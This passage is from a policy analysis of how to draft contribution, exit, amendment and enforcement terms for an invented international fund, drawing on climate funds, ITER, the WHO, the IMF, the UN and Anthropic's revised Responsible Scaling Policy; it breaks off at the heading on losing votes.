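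| Cut recalculated each year from the previous year's receipts | $78m | $178m |
| Cut equal to A's own shortfall, as in IDA's sixth round | Nothing | $100m |

The harshest rule gives A the strongest reason to stay, because leaving ends the fund. That may deter a government that values the fund but hopes others will pay for it. A government that no longer wants the fund would lose little by leaving, and the clause would let B, C, D and E leave too.

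### Limiting the damage

The simplest fix is a condition that lapses once the contributors have met it. A 70 per cent threshold would decide whether the invented fund starts, and after that the other contributors would still be bound by their pledges if A withdrew. The Green Climate Fund's threshold works this way, because it only determines when the Fund may begin committing money. After the United States cancelled its pledges, the Fund still began 2026 with more than $4.1 billion to commit to projects, according to Climate Funds Update.

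The drawback is that the threshold no longer protects anyone after the start. A could sign, bring in the other four, and stop paying a year later, as the UK did with half its contribution two years into the current round. B's parliament may refuse those terms. The fund can partly protect B by asking A to pay more of its contribution early.

A step-down threshold lets a useful fund go ahead even if one government refuses to join. The invented fund could require 70 per cent by June and, if it fell short, start a smaller programme in December at 50 per cent. But A's contribution is needed to reach 70 per cent and not to reach 50, so A may wait for the smaller fund and benefit without contributing. The step-down should therefore come late and shrink the programme enough that A would notice the loss.

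Contributors that insist on a pro rata clause can accept a cap on the cut. With a 10 per cent cap, the other four would withhold $24 million after A left, instead of $96 million. The cap gives them less protection against paying for A's share of the benefits, and it weakens the threat to A. The clause should also be triggered only by large contributors. Under IDA's 20 per cent rule, a missed payment by A would trigger it, but one by B, whose share is exactly 20 per cent, would not.

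The other donors can also pay the trustee and let it delay using the money. Some contributions to the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, were "paid but not released" because donors had used their pro rata right. The trustee could not count that money when calculating how much the facility could allocate. Paying this way is better than not paying, but it still delays projects.

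Such a delay needs a time limit. In late 2025 the United States still owed $88 million from the facility's second round, which dates from 1998, according to the Global Environment Facility's *Financial Considerations for the GEF-9 Replenishment* (2025). A rule that held back the other donors' money until the United States paid could have delayed it for more than 25 years. The invented fund could hold back 10 per cent of the others' instalments for at most two years, then release it whether or not A had paid.

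Finally, the agreement can give the fund time to replace A before any cuts begin. Replacing A's $40 million a year would require the other four to raise their payments by two-thirds, which is probably too much, so the fund would need new contributors too. It could get standby promises from them in advance. The Green Climate Fund (2026) has proposed accepting guarantees from contributors in its next round, as "binding commitments that are callable upon the occurrence of predefined trigger events". The proposal is meant mainly to help the Fund bear financial risks and raise more money, but a fund could make a large contributor's withdrawal one of the trigger events.

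Replacement makes it easier for A to leave if A knows that someone else will pay. The fund could reduce the temptation by giving A's votes to the replacement and continuing to claim the $160 million from A. If A later paid, the fund could use the money to extend its work or reimburse the governments that had stepped in.

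## Writing the terms of exit

If A stops paying and another government steps in, the invented fund will still seek the money A promised. The fund's exit terms determine how much of it the fund can claim. The five governments need to settle these terms at the start, because a government that has already decided to leave has no reason to agree to pay for leaving.

Drafters have seven main clauses to choose from and usually combine several.

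| Clause | Effect on a contributor that wants to leave | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No right to leave | It owes everything until the agreement ends or the others release it | It may simply stop paying |
| Minimum period of membership | It cannot leave for the first few years | The protection runs out |
| Notice | It stays bound for some months after announcing its exit | No payment may fall due in that time |
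| Duty to state reasons | It has to explain itself to the others | Almost any explanation will do |
| Payment of accrued obligations | It still owes sums that fell due before it left | Later instalments may lapse |
| Share of future costs | It helps pay for projects the fund has already started | The two sides may disagree about the amount |
| Forfeited assets | It loses its votes and any claim to a refund | A government that has lost interest may not mind |

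The notice period for withdrawal should be at least as long as the gap between payments. If a contributor owes a fund $40 million every 31 March and the notice period is four months, it can give notice on 1 April, leave on 1 August and never pay again. Notice periods are often short. Among 86 agreements analysed in Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), four months falls at the 28th percentile, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), though most required longer.

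A duty to state reasons protects a fund even less. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state that withdraws must disclose the extraordinary events behind its decision. This has not prevented disputes over whether an exit is legitimate, and Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal. A could meet such a duty by citing a budget deficit, and the fund would still not get the money.

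### The default rules

If a treaty leaves some of these points open, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* supplies default rules. Four articles matter most:

- Article 54 allows a party to leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- Article 56 covers treaties with no exit clause. A party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must then give at least 12 months' notice.
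- Article 62 allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions.
- Article 70 releases a party from further performance once its exit takes effect. It preserves rights and obligations that arose from carrying out the treaty before then.

Article 70 leaves unclear whether a party that withdraws still owes later instalments, which can cost a fund a lot of money. Suppose A's exit takes effect in April 2029. A clearly owes the instalment that fell due in March 2029, but it can argue that paying the 2030 and 2031 instalments would be further performance, from which the article releases it. The parties may agree on a different rule, so a drafter who wants the later instalments to remain payable has to write that into the agreement.

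A would struggle to use Article 62. The change must be one that the parties did not foresee and must "radically" transform the obligations that remain, and the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. The other parties knew that A holds elections and sometimes runs deficits, and neither alters the $40 million it owes each year. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that political and economic change had released it from a treaty to build dams on the Danube. A state that relies on Article 62 must also tell the other parties why and, except in urgent cases, give them at least three months to object.

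Two other rules in the Vienna Convention also help a fund. Under Article 44, a party that withdraws must normally leave the whole treaty, so it cannot use a right to withdraw to cut its contribution in half. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because departures leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force. Both rules are defaults that the parties can change. Article 55 covers only the number of parties, so it does not settle whether a threshold based on pledges still applies once the treaty is in force.

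### ITER, Kyoto and Paris

Exit terms in real agreements range from very strict to fairly loose.

| Agreement | Terms of exit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ITER (2006) | None for ten years, and none at all for the host; a leaver still owes its share of construction | No party has left |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | After three years, with one year's notice | Canada left in December 2012 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | After three years, with one year's notice | The United States left in 2020 and again in 2026 |
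| Constitution of the World Health Organization (1946) | No clause; the United States reserved a right to leave with one year's notice, if it paid its dues | The United States declared its exit complete in January 2026 without paying |

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven parties are building in France. Their agreement runs for an initial 35 years (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). After the first ten years, any party except the host, the European Atomic Energy Community, may give notice of withdrawal. The withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, between one and two years after notice.

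A party that leaves still owes its full share of the construction cost, which is about 45 per cent for the host and about 9 per cent for each of the other six. If it leaves once the reactor is running, it also owes its agreed share of the decommissioning cost. Such strict terms make sense for a reactor, because a half-built one is worth very little and one departure could waste what the others have spent.

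The ITER agreement's terms have not guaranteed steady payment. Congress cut the American contribution to almost nothing for 2008, a few months after the agreement took effect and nearly ten years before the United States could have left. The other parties could not force payment, because the agreement's dispute rules provide for consultation and mediation and allow arbitration only if the parties concerned agree to it.

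Canada's departure from the Kyoto Protocol shows why the timing of an obligation matters. Canada had promised to bring its average emissions for 2008–12 to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but its emissions were far above that. It gave notice in December 2011 and left on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended and well before the other parties could check whether it had met its target. A party whose agreement only required "$200 million by the end of 2031" could likewise withdraw shortly before the deadline. Annual instalments prevent this, because each one becomes a debt on its own due date.

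The Paris Agreement has the same exit terms as Kyoto. President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the three-year minimum kept him from giving notice until November 2019. The exit took effect a year later, the day after the 2020 election, and Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the minimum period had passed, and the second exit took only a year.

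These terms delayed withdrawal but did not secure any money. The Paris Agreement does not fix what each country has to pay, so Trump could refuse further payments to the Green Climate Fund in 2017 while the United States was still a party. A long notice period protects only the payments that the withdrawing country owes during it.

### The American exit from the WHO

The United States joined the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, in 1948 on the condition that it could leave. Congress required one year's notice and provided that the country's financial obligations "shall be met in full for the organization's current fiscal year", according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* (2026).

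A year's notice can save a membership if a new government takes office before the year ends, as happened the first time the United States tried to leave the World Health Organization. The Trump administration gave notice in July 2020, and Weed and Gill's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* explains that under the terms of 1948 the exit would have taken effect on 6 July 2021. The Biden administration revoked the notice in January 2021, which the Vienna Convention allows before a notice takes effect, according to Think Global Health's *The WHO Could Mend Its U.S. Breakup by Playing the Waiting Game*. The notice to leave the Paris Agreement had run out before Biden took office, so the United States had to rejoin.

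Trump tried again when he returned to office. WHO (2025) records an American notice of withdrawal dated 22 January 2025, to take effect one year later. On that day in 2026, the United States declared that it had left, although it had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025. *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that WHO's director-general put the unpaid dues at $260.6 million, while The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* gives about $280 million.

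The amount the United States had to pay before leaving the WHO is uncertain because the "current fiscal year" could mean the year of the notice or the year the exit takes effect (Bosi 2026, *Can the US Leave the WHO*). Bosi puts the debt at $133 million or more and concludes that the United States has not met the condition.

An American official denied that the 1948 law makes payment a condition of leaving, according to Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*. Lawrence Gostin, a health-law scholar at Georgetown University, called the exit a clear violation of American law but expected Trump to get away with it. Brett Schaefer of the conservative American Enterprise Institute told Michigan Public (2026) that a sovereign country is entitled to leave. Schaefer's view is hard to reconcile with the law's wording, though it describes what happened quite well.

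WHO's director-general took the opposite view in a legal report, finding no general right to leave and relying partly on Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, as Just Security explains. WHO's executive board avoided the question in February 2026, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). In May a committee of member states agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the dues for 2024–25 remained unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, WHO's former legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch that this decision means WHO still regards the United States as a member. In October 2026 the American notification was still "pending consideration", according to a notice on WHO's website.

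Argentina, which also announced that it was leaving in 2025, had reserved no such right. The member states took note of its announcement and decided that no further action was desirable "at this stage". *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that this left Argentina's legal status unresolved. WHO had treated seven Soviet-bloc countries similarly when they tried to leave in 1949 and 1950. It listed them as inactive members and let them return a few years later after paying a fraction of what they owed. Omitting an exit clause made it easier for those countries to return, but it did not make them pay their contributions while they were away.

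The 1948 condition protects only American dues, and full payment of those would have covered only a small part of WHO's loss. The United States had been paying an average of $111 million a year in dues and roughly $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to The Independent. WHO cut its planned budget by 21 per cent, to $4.2 billion, and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff.

Another drawback of the 1948 wording is that it makes payment a condition of leaving. A country that refuses to pay may therefore remain a member on paper and owe more dues every year, and the organisation cannot tell whether to plan for its return. Under ITER's terms, a party can leave before settling its account, but it still owes its construction debt. A fund would do better to follow ITER, because both sides then know who is still a member and can dispute only the money.

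### What A would owe

Suppose A's new government pays the second instalment in March 2028 and gives notice the next day. A has paid $80 million and has $120 million left to pay, in instalments due in 2029, 2030 and 2031. The five governments' remaining instalments total $300 million, and the fund has already signed grants that will use $180 million (60 per cent) of that. A's 40 per cent share of those grants is $72 million.

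| Exit terms | A still pays | A saves by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate exit, with no further liability | Nothing | $120m |
| One year's notice | $40m | $80m |
| Three-year minimum, then one year's notice | $80m | $40m |
| Share of grants already signed | $72m | $48m |
| One year's notice plus share of signed grants, with the same money counting towards both | $72m | $48m |
| One year's notice plus share of signed grants, counted separately | $112m | $8m |
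| No exit before the end of 2031 | $120m | Nothing |

In the row with the three-year minimum, we assume that the agreement took effect in January 2027. A could then give notice in January 2030 and leave in January 2031, after paying two more instalments.

If the agreement combines notice with liability for signed grants, it has to specify whether A's $40 million payment during the notice year counts towards its share of those grants. A owes $72 million in total if the payment counts and $112 million if it doesn't. Counting it seems fairer, because the fund would use that payment, the March 2029 instalment, to pay for those grants. A would then pay $40 million in 2029 and the other $32 million later.

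The agreement also needs a cutoff date for the grants that count toward A's bill. If the cutoff is the day A leaves, the fund can increase the bill by signing more grants during the notice year. Another $60 million of grants would add $24 million. If the cutoff is the day A gives notice, grants signed during the notice year would not add to the bill, although the fund might still hurry to sign grants when it sees that A may leave.

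This clause works only for a fund that signs grants before it has the money for them. The Green Climate Fund commits only money it already holds, so a leaver's share of unfunded grants there would be zero. A fund like that would need to base the charge on something else, such as a fixed percentage of the leaver's remaining pledge. At 60 per cent, A would again owe $72 million.

Exit charges also affect whether A gives notice. Without a charge, leaving saves A $120 million. With liability for signed grants, A saves $48 million and gives up its influence over how the fund spends the rest. That may be enough to keep an undecided government in the fund. All these figures are based on what A owes, and getting A to pay is a separate problem.

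### Whether strict terms keep governments out

Critics of strict exit terms argue that governments will refuse to join, or will join and promise very little. The history of WHO supports them. The United States insisted on a right to leave before joining in 1948, then stayed for more than 75 years and became the largest contributor. If WHO had refused that condition, it might have started without its main source of money.

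Finke argues that signatories are more likely to violate an agreement if they have no acceptable way out, so strict terms can also lead to violations. For a fund, that would mean a government that stops paying but remains a member, possibly with a vote.

The economic case for allowing exit is that a government will promise more if it knows it can leave when circumstances turn against it. B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made this argument about trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, escape clauses help governments reach and keep agreements, but using a clause has to carry a penalty. Without one, governments use the clause whenever keeping the promise is inconvenient. The model covers temporary escapes from trade rules, not permanent exits from funds, but the same reasoning supports letting A leave and charging it for doing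 so.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that A will want to withdraw after the second instalment, and that A will pledge the full $200 million only if the terms allow it to withdraw.

| Terms | A pays if it stays | A pays in total if it leaves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's notice | $200m | $120m | $176m |
| One year's notice and share of signed grants, counted once | $200m | $152m | about $186m |

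A fund that allowed no exit would do better than this only if A still pledged more than about $186 million. If A pledged only $120 million, the fund would receive about $66 million less on average than if it allowed exit. This comparison also assumes that A would keep paying after it wanted to leave, and the American payments to ITER in 2008 give some reason to doubt that.

ITER is nevertheless evidence against the critics, since seven parties, including the United States, China and Russia, accepted a ten-year lock-in. Their reasons were unusual, because much of what they contribute is equipment their own industries can build, and members receive rights to use the technology the project produces. A fund that gives grants to other countries offers its contributors much less in return, so it probably cannot ask for terms as strict.

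The figures from Koremenos and Nau describe what negotiators wrote into their agreements, but they do not show whether longer notice made governments stay. Governments that already intend to remain may be more willing to accept strict terms. If so, comparing agreements with strict terms to those with loose ones would exaggerate the terms' effect.

In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945, so formal exits had been rare. States were more likely to leave when their interests had diverged from those of other members, when other states had left, and when the organisation had few democratic members. Nationalism at home was not the main factor.

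Because withdrawals are linked to earlier departures, A's exit from the invented fund might encourage B to follow even without a pro rata clause. But this link is a correlation, and the study covers only formal withdrawals, so it misses governments that remain members but stop paying. Its data also predate the recent American exits. In January 2026, the month the United States left the Green Climate Fund, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies in a single day (RTTNews, 2026). Some of the 66 may not meet the study's definition of an organisation, but a drafter can no longer assume that exits will be as rare as before.

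For the invented fund, notice combined with a charge for signed grants is a reasonable compromise. It leaves each government a way out and protects the projects that others have begun in reliance on its money. The clause could read:

1. A contributor may withdraw by written notice to the trustee. The withdrawal takes effect 12 months after the trustee receives the notice.
2. The contributor shall pay every instalment that falls due before the withdrawal takes effect.
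3. The contributor shall also pay its share of all grants that the fund had signed when the trustee received the notice, less any payment under paragraph 2. It shall pay this sum on the dates of its remaining instalments.
4. Paragraphs 2 and 3 survive the withdrawal.
5. A contributor that reduces its contribution withdraws the amount of the reduction, and paragraphs 1 to 4 apply to that amount.

The last paragraph covers cuts like the UK's at the Green Climate Fund, where a contributor wants to stay but pay half. If A halved its remaining $120 million pledge the day after the second instalment, it would owe the $60 million it still pledged, plus $36 million on the part it had withdrawn. It would pay $96 million in total, so the cut would save it $24 million instead of $60 million.

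## Setting the rules for changing the commitment

The clause that charges A for reducing its contribution protects the fund only if A cannot get the clause changed. If the contributors can rewrite their agreement by a simple vote, A can pay less without withdrawing or defaulting by persuading enough of the others to lower its debt.

Under the Vienna Convention, if a treaty has no amendment rule, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Contributors have less protection against changes to each other's commitments when a fund signs a separate agreement with each of them, as the Green Climate Fund does. The governments that pledged alongside the UK had no vote as contributors on amending the UK's agreement, although some of them sit on the Fund's board.

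### Who can weaken the duty and who can block an update

Suppose all five governments in the invented fund sign one agreement. Government A has paid its first $40 million and wants to halve the remaining $160 million. The other four want to amend the agreement so that late payers lose their votes, which A opposes.

| Amendment rule | Who can halve A's debt | Who can block the update |
|---|---|---|
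| Unanimity | All five together | Any one government |
| Two-thirds, one vote each | A and any three others | Any two governments |
| Two-thirds, weighted by pledge | A, C and D, or A, B and one other | A alone |
| 85%, weighted by pledge | A, B and any two others | A alone or B alone |
| Tacit acceptance (a change binds unless a party objects in time) | A, if nobody objects | Any one government |
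| Independent body | The body | The body |

Requiring unanimous consent for changes protects the debt best, but it lets E, with 10 per cent of the money, block any change the other four want. E can also demand something in return for its consent. If the agreement becomes badly out of date as a result, governments may ignore it or leave.

Weighting votes by contribution serves this fund badly, though it seems fair to the largest payers. The other four hold only 60 per cent of the votes, so they cannot reach two-thirds without A. A needs only the votes of C and D to halve its debt, and it can win them over by offering to halve theirs too. The fund would then lose $80 million from A and $30 million each from C and D, even if B and E objected.

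If a rule bars contributors from voting on their own debts, A loses its veto over how the fund treats its arrears. The other four governments hold 60 votes, so a two-thirds majority takes 40. Any three of them can pass a decision, and any two can block one.

The clause should require "at least" two-thirds of the votes, not "more than" two-thirds, because B holds exactly a third of the 60 votes and would otherwise gain a veto. If A, C and D propose to cut all their debts together, none of them should vote, but B would then hold two-thirds of the remaining votes, enough to approve the cut alone. The clause should therefore require at least two governments to consent. Any increase in A's debt should need A's agreement, so that the others cannot raise it while A cannot vote.

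Even a unanimity rule can't protect the commitment if all five governments want to pay less, since they are all debtors and the people the fund is meant to help have no vote. The fund can also require consent from the trustee or from representatives of the recipients before any government's debt is reduced.

### Silence and outside bodies

Tacit acceptance suits technical changes that nobody opposes but few parliaments would find time to approve. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, for example, most technical amendments take effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose combined merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Under the treaty's 1960 version, two-thirds of the parties had to accept each amendment expressly, and several sets of amendments never took effect.

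When a proposed change affects a debt, silence should count as rejection. Otherwise, a government that overlooked a letter from the trustee could lose its chance to object to an $80 million cut. The hypothetical fund could use tacit acceptance for changes to reporting forms and accounting standards, but require express votes on money.

An independent body can act faster than five governments and has no debt of its own to reduce. But A could put pressure on whoever appoints its members. A narrow mandate limits the damage. For example, the trustee might be allowed to postpone an instalment by up to six months after a natural disaster, but not to cancel one.

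### Renegotiation under pressure

A high threshold can block an update, as it can at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Each member's quota determines how much money it provides and most of its voting power. Under the IMF's Articles of Agreement, any change in quotas needs 85 per cent of the votes, and no member's quota can change without its consent. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, so the other members cannot reach 85 per cent without it.

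In 2010 the IMF's governors, including the American governor, approved a package that doubled total quotas. The package depended on an amendment to the Articles, which also had to be accepted by members with 85 per cent of the votes. The US Congress did not approve it until December 2015, so the package took effect only in January 2016. The threshold would protect the IMF if members tried to weaken their duties, but here it delayed an increase in those duties for five years.

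The United States has no veto over UN dues, because every member has one vote in the General Assembly, but it got its share lowered by not paying. By the late 1990s the UN calculated that the country owed more than $1 billion. In 1999 Congress passed a law offering $926 million towards the arrears, on conditions that included smaller American shares of UN budgets. In December 2000 the Assembly lowered the maximum share of the regular budget, which only the United States was paying, from 25 to 22 per cent. The media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the gap in the first year, and Congress released the largest part of the arrears money in 2001.

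The Assembly's voting rule let the other members refuse, but refusing would have left the UN short of money it needed. The invented fund would face the same choice if A offered to pay $80 million promptly in exchange for cancelling the other $80 million. If A would otherwise pay either all $160 million or nothing, the fund should accept only if it thinks the chance of full payment is below 50 per cent.

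That calculation leaves out the other contributors. If B saw the deal and also got half of its remaining $80 million cancelled, accepting A's offer would bring in a net gain of only $40 million. The fund should then accept only if the chance that A pays in full is below 25 per cent. A rule barring contributors from requesting a reduction while they are in arrears would weaken A's position, because A could not start a negotiation by withholding money.

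### Promises that their author can rewrite alone

Companies often make pledges that no one else is party to, such as OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, made one in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks such as AI that helps people build biological weapons. Anthropic promised restraint instead of money, but the question of who has to agree before the promise changes is the same.

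Under the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic would pause training a new model if it was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had, and would resume once that security was in place. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes to the policy. The board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, but did not need the Trust's agreement.

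On 24 February 2026 the company used this procedure to drop the pause pledge. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay a very capable model only in two situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
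- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic decides for itself whether it is in either situation.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had shifted their focus from safety rules to economic growth and competitiveness. One company might also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

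The company also said that if one developer pauses while its rivals continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, a problem like the one X and Y face. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports another argument for the change. Crossing a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit crossing one.

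They also object that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argue that a pause would have been a believable warning to governments because it would have been costly, and that it would have attracted more attention than a published report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends the release. The new policy requires such risk reports and a public list of safety goals, but Anthropic sets the goals and mostly judges its own progress.

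Critics and defenders disagree about how firm the old promise was. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. He accepts that people easily got the impression it was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A reader replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had never described the policy to them as depending on what other companies did. The reader argued that Anthropic could have stated this directly in the policy if that was the intention.

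The dispute has also made other promises less believable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably, because the company kept its existing safeguards and they think it is better to drop a pledge openly than to keep one it would not honour. This is a good defence of Anthropic's candour, but it also supports the critics' view of the old pledge. A company has the strongest reason to amend a promise to pause when pausing is expensive, which is also when a pause matters most. Anthropic could have made a weaker promise that was harder to drop, by making it conditional on competitors from the start and requiring the Trust's approval to change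 it.

Control over its own policy has also let the company make many smaller changes, some strengthening the policy and others weakening it. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that in the policy's first year it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed testing. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the minimum audience for unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. A rule requiring outside consent might have stopped the July change, but it could also have delayed the Trust's new review powers.

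A company can do more than it has promised. In November 2026, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called the company's voluntary measures first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time" and proposed legislation on the same principles. Until such a law passes, Anthropic can end the measures at any time.

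### Locking the sum and leaving the use open

A shared fund also has to adapt, because a project that seemed sensible in 2027 may be pointless by 2030. The usual compromise is to make the amount and duration of each contribution very hard to change but let a board decide how to spend the money. Governments are most tempted to reopen the amount, while new information mostly affects how the money should be spent.

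The Green Climate Fund divides its rules in a similar way. In June 2026, staff proposed that the contributions policy for 2028–31 keep the earlier conditions on the legal form, size, currency and timing of contributions, as well as the same permitted uses of grants and loans. The board could still change the ceiling on total borrowing from contributors, the limit on each contributor's loan and the extra grant money lenders must provide.

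Staff left an important rule out of the contributions policy, the method for calculating how much the Fund can promise to projects. The Fund is replacing its cash-based method with one that takes more account of its capital and liquidity, and staff saw no need for the policy to cover the new method because it does not belong to any one round. Leaving it out makes the method easier to improve, but a contributor that cares how much risk the Fund takes would have to watch for changes outside the policy.

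For the invented fund, the rules could look like this:

| Term | Who has to agree to a change |
|---|---|
| Reducing or postponing a contribution | Two-thirds of the other contributors' votes, at least two governments, and the trustee |
| Increasing a contribution | The contributor concerned |
| The fund's general purpose | All five governments |
| Which projects receive money | A simple majority of the board, with one vote per government |
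| Reporting and accounting rules | Nobody, unless a government objects within 60 days |
| The amendment rules themselves | All five governments |

The last row closes a common loophole. If a two-thirds vote could change the amendment rules, A, C and D could repeal the ban on voting on their own debts and then reduce what they owe.

The fund's general purpose should also be protected from change, because A could otherwise complain that the fund was spending A's money on something A had never agreed to support. The purpose should be broad enough for the board to change projects without giving A that argument.

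### Review dates and sunset clauses

A review clause requires the parties to reconsider the agreement on a set date, but the agreement continues if they cannot agree on changes. A sunset clause ends the agreement on a set date unless they renew it. A veto can therefore have opposite effects under the two clauses. If changes and renewal each need a two-thirds weighted vote, A can block either with its 40 per cent. Blocking changes after a review keeps the other contributors' duties in force, while blocking renewal under a sunset clause ends everyone's duties.

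Sunset clauses can make a government more willing to sign, because its parliament knows when the obligation will end. They also force a fund to show that it is still useful. But a good rule can expire because nobody found time to renew it, as the American matching limit for the Global Fund did. A contributor that wants to leave also only has to wait until the obligation ends.

Starting early reduces the risk of a gap between funding rounds. The Green Climate Fund has to begin preparing each new round 30 months into the current four-year round, 18 months before it ends. The proposed timetable for the next round is still tight, because the board may not endorse the pledges until 31 December 2027, the day before the round begins.

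A review of how well a fund is working carries a different risk, because a government may use it to reopen discussion of its own contribution. The invented fund could hold a review in its third year but limit it to projects, management and reporting. Any request to pay less would have to go through the harder procedure.

A sunset clause is more useful when it applies to relief from a duty. If A has a genuine budget crisis, the other members could let it pay $20 million a year for two years, after which its instalments would return to $40 million unless they voted to extend the relief. The fund would lose $40 million instead of the $80 million that a permanent cut would cost.

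## Detecting non-payment and enforcing the debt

Strict amendment rules can stop A from getting its debt reduced but cannot make A pay. If A misses the $40 million due on 31 March 2028, the fund has to notice quickly, tell the other contributors and have some way to respond.

### What a fund should publish

Under its 2023 draft policy, the Green Climate Fund responds to missed payments and uncashed promissory notes as it does to unsigned pledges, with public notices and quarterly letters until the contributor corrects the failure. A quarterly letter can arrive almost three months after a missed payment, so the invented fund should write to the contributor within a week and tell the other four governments at the same time.

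A tracker that shows only pledges and payments can hide a default. At the end of April 2028, a better one for the invented fund would include these columns:

| | Original pledge | Cancelled | Due so far | Paid so far | Overdue | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200m | $0 | $80m | $40m | $40m | 30 |
| B | $100m | $0 | $40m | $40m | $0 | – |

Without the "due so far" column, A would appear to have paid 20 per cent of its pledge and B 40 per cent, a difference that could reflect different payment schedules. The "cancelled" column keeps a record of pledged money that was later cancelled.

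Each January, the fund could also ask whether the March instalment is in the contributor's budget and whether the legislature has approved it. If either answer is no, the fund would have two months to slow its spending.

The agreement has to define "overdue", because debtors dispute what counts as overdue. In May 2026 the UN said the United States owed it more than $4 billion, while Washington said the figure was much lower, according to The Straits Times' *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. Part of the debt exists because the United States habitually pays some of its dues about a year late, a practice that the Congressional Research Service traces to President Reagan's withholding in the 1980s. Another part exists because American law caps payments at 25 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, although the UN charges the country 26.15 per cent.

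The UN charges no interest on unpaid dues, so a member can save money by paying late. The American share of the 2026 regular budget is about $759 million, so paying a year late saves the United States about $30 million if it borrows at 4 per cent. The invented fund could charge A 8 per cent interest. A year's delay on $40 million would then cost A $3.2 million and save it only $1.6 million in borrowing costs at the same 4 per cent rate. However, a government that refuses to pay the debt may also refuse to pay the interest.

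### Publicity and suspended services

Once a payment is overdue, a fund can choose from a range of sanctions, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Sanction | Typical trigger | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | A missed due date | Useful as a reminder, but large debtors can ignore it |
| Suspended services | Arrears above a set limit | Depends on whether the debtor uses the services |
| Lost votes | Two years' arrears at the UN | Many small debtors pay, while the largest stay just below the limit |
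| Set-off | The fund owes the debtor money | Reliable, but only up to the amount the fund owes |
| Forfeited collateral | Default after a grace period | Little tested, and governments have avoided using similar penalties |
| Litigation | A breach, plus consent to a court or arbitrator | Rare and slow |

The UN has the longest record of using publicity against non-payment. By 30 September 2026, 141 of its 193 members had paid their regular dues in full, but only 55 had done so within the 30 days allowed, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). The other 52 members owed $1.46 billion. The United States owed $1.31 billion of that and another $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026).

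Other governments criticise the United States cautiously. India's delegate complained that "one member state" owed over 90 per cent of the regular arrears, but did not name it. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, used the same phrase and said the debtor had "the capacity to pay" (United Nations, 2026). Governments that need American goodwill for other reasons are poorly placed to shame the United States into paying.

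A fund can also withhold services from a debtor. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, pauses technical assistance to members that do not pay. This puts the most pressure on poorer members, because rich contributors seldom need the assistance.

### Losing the vote

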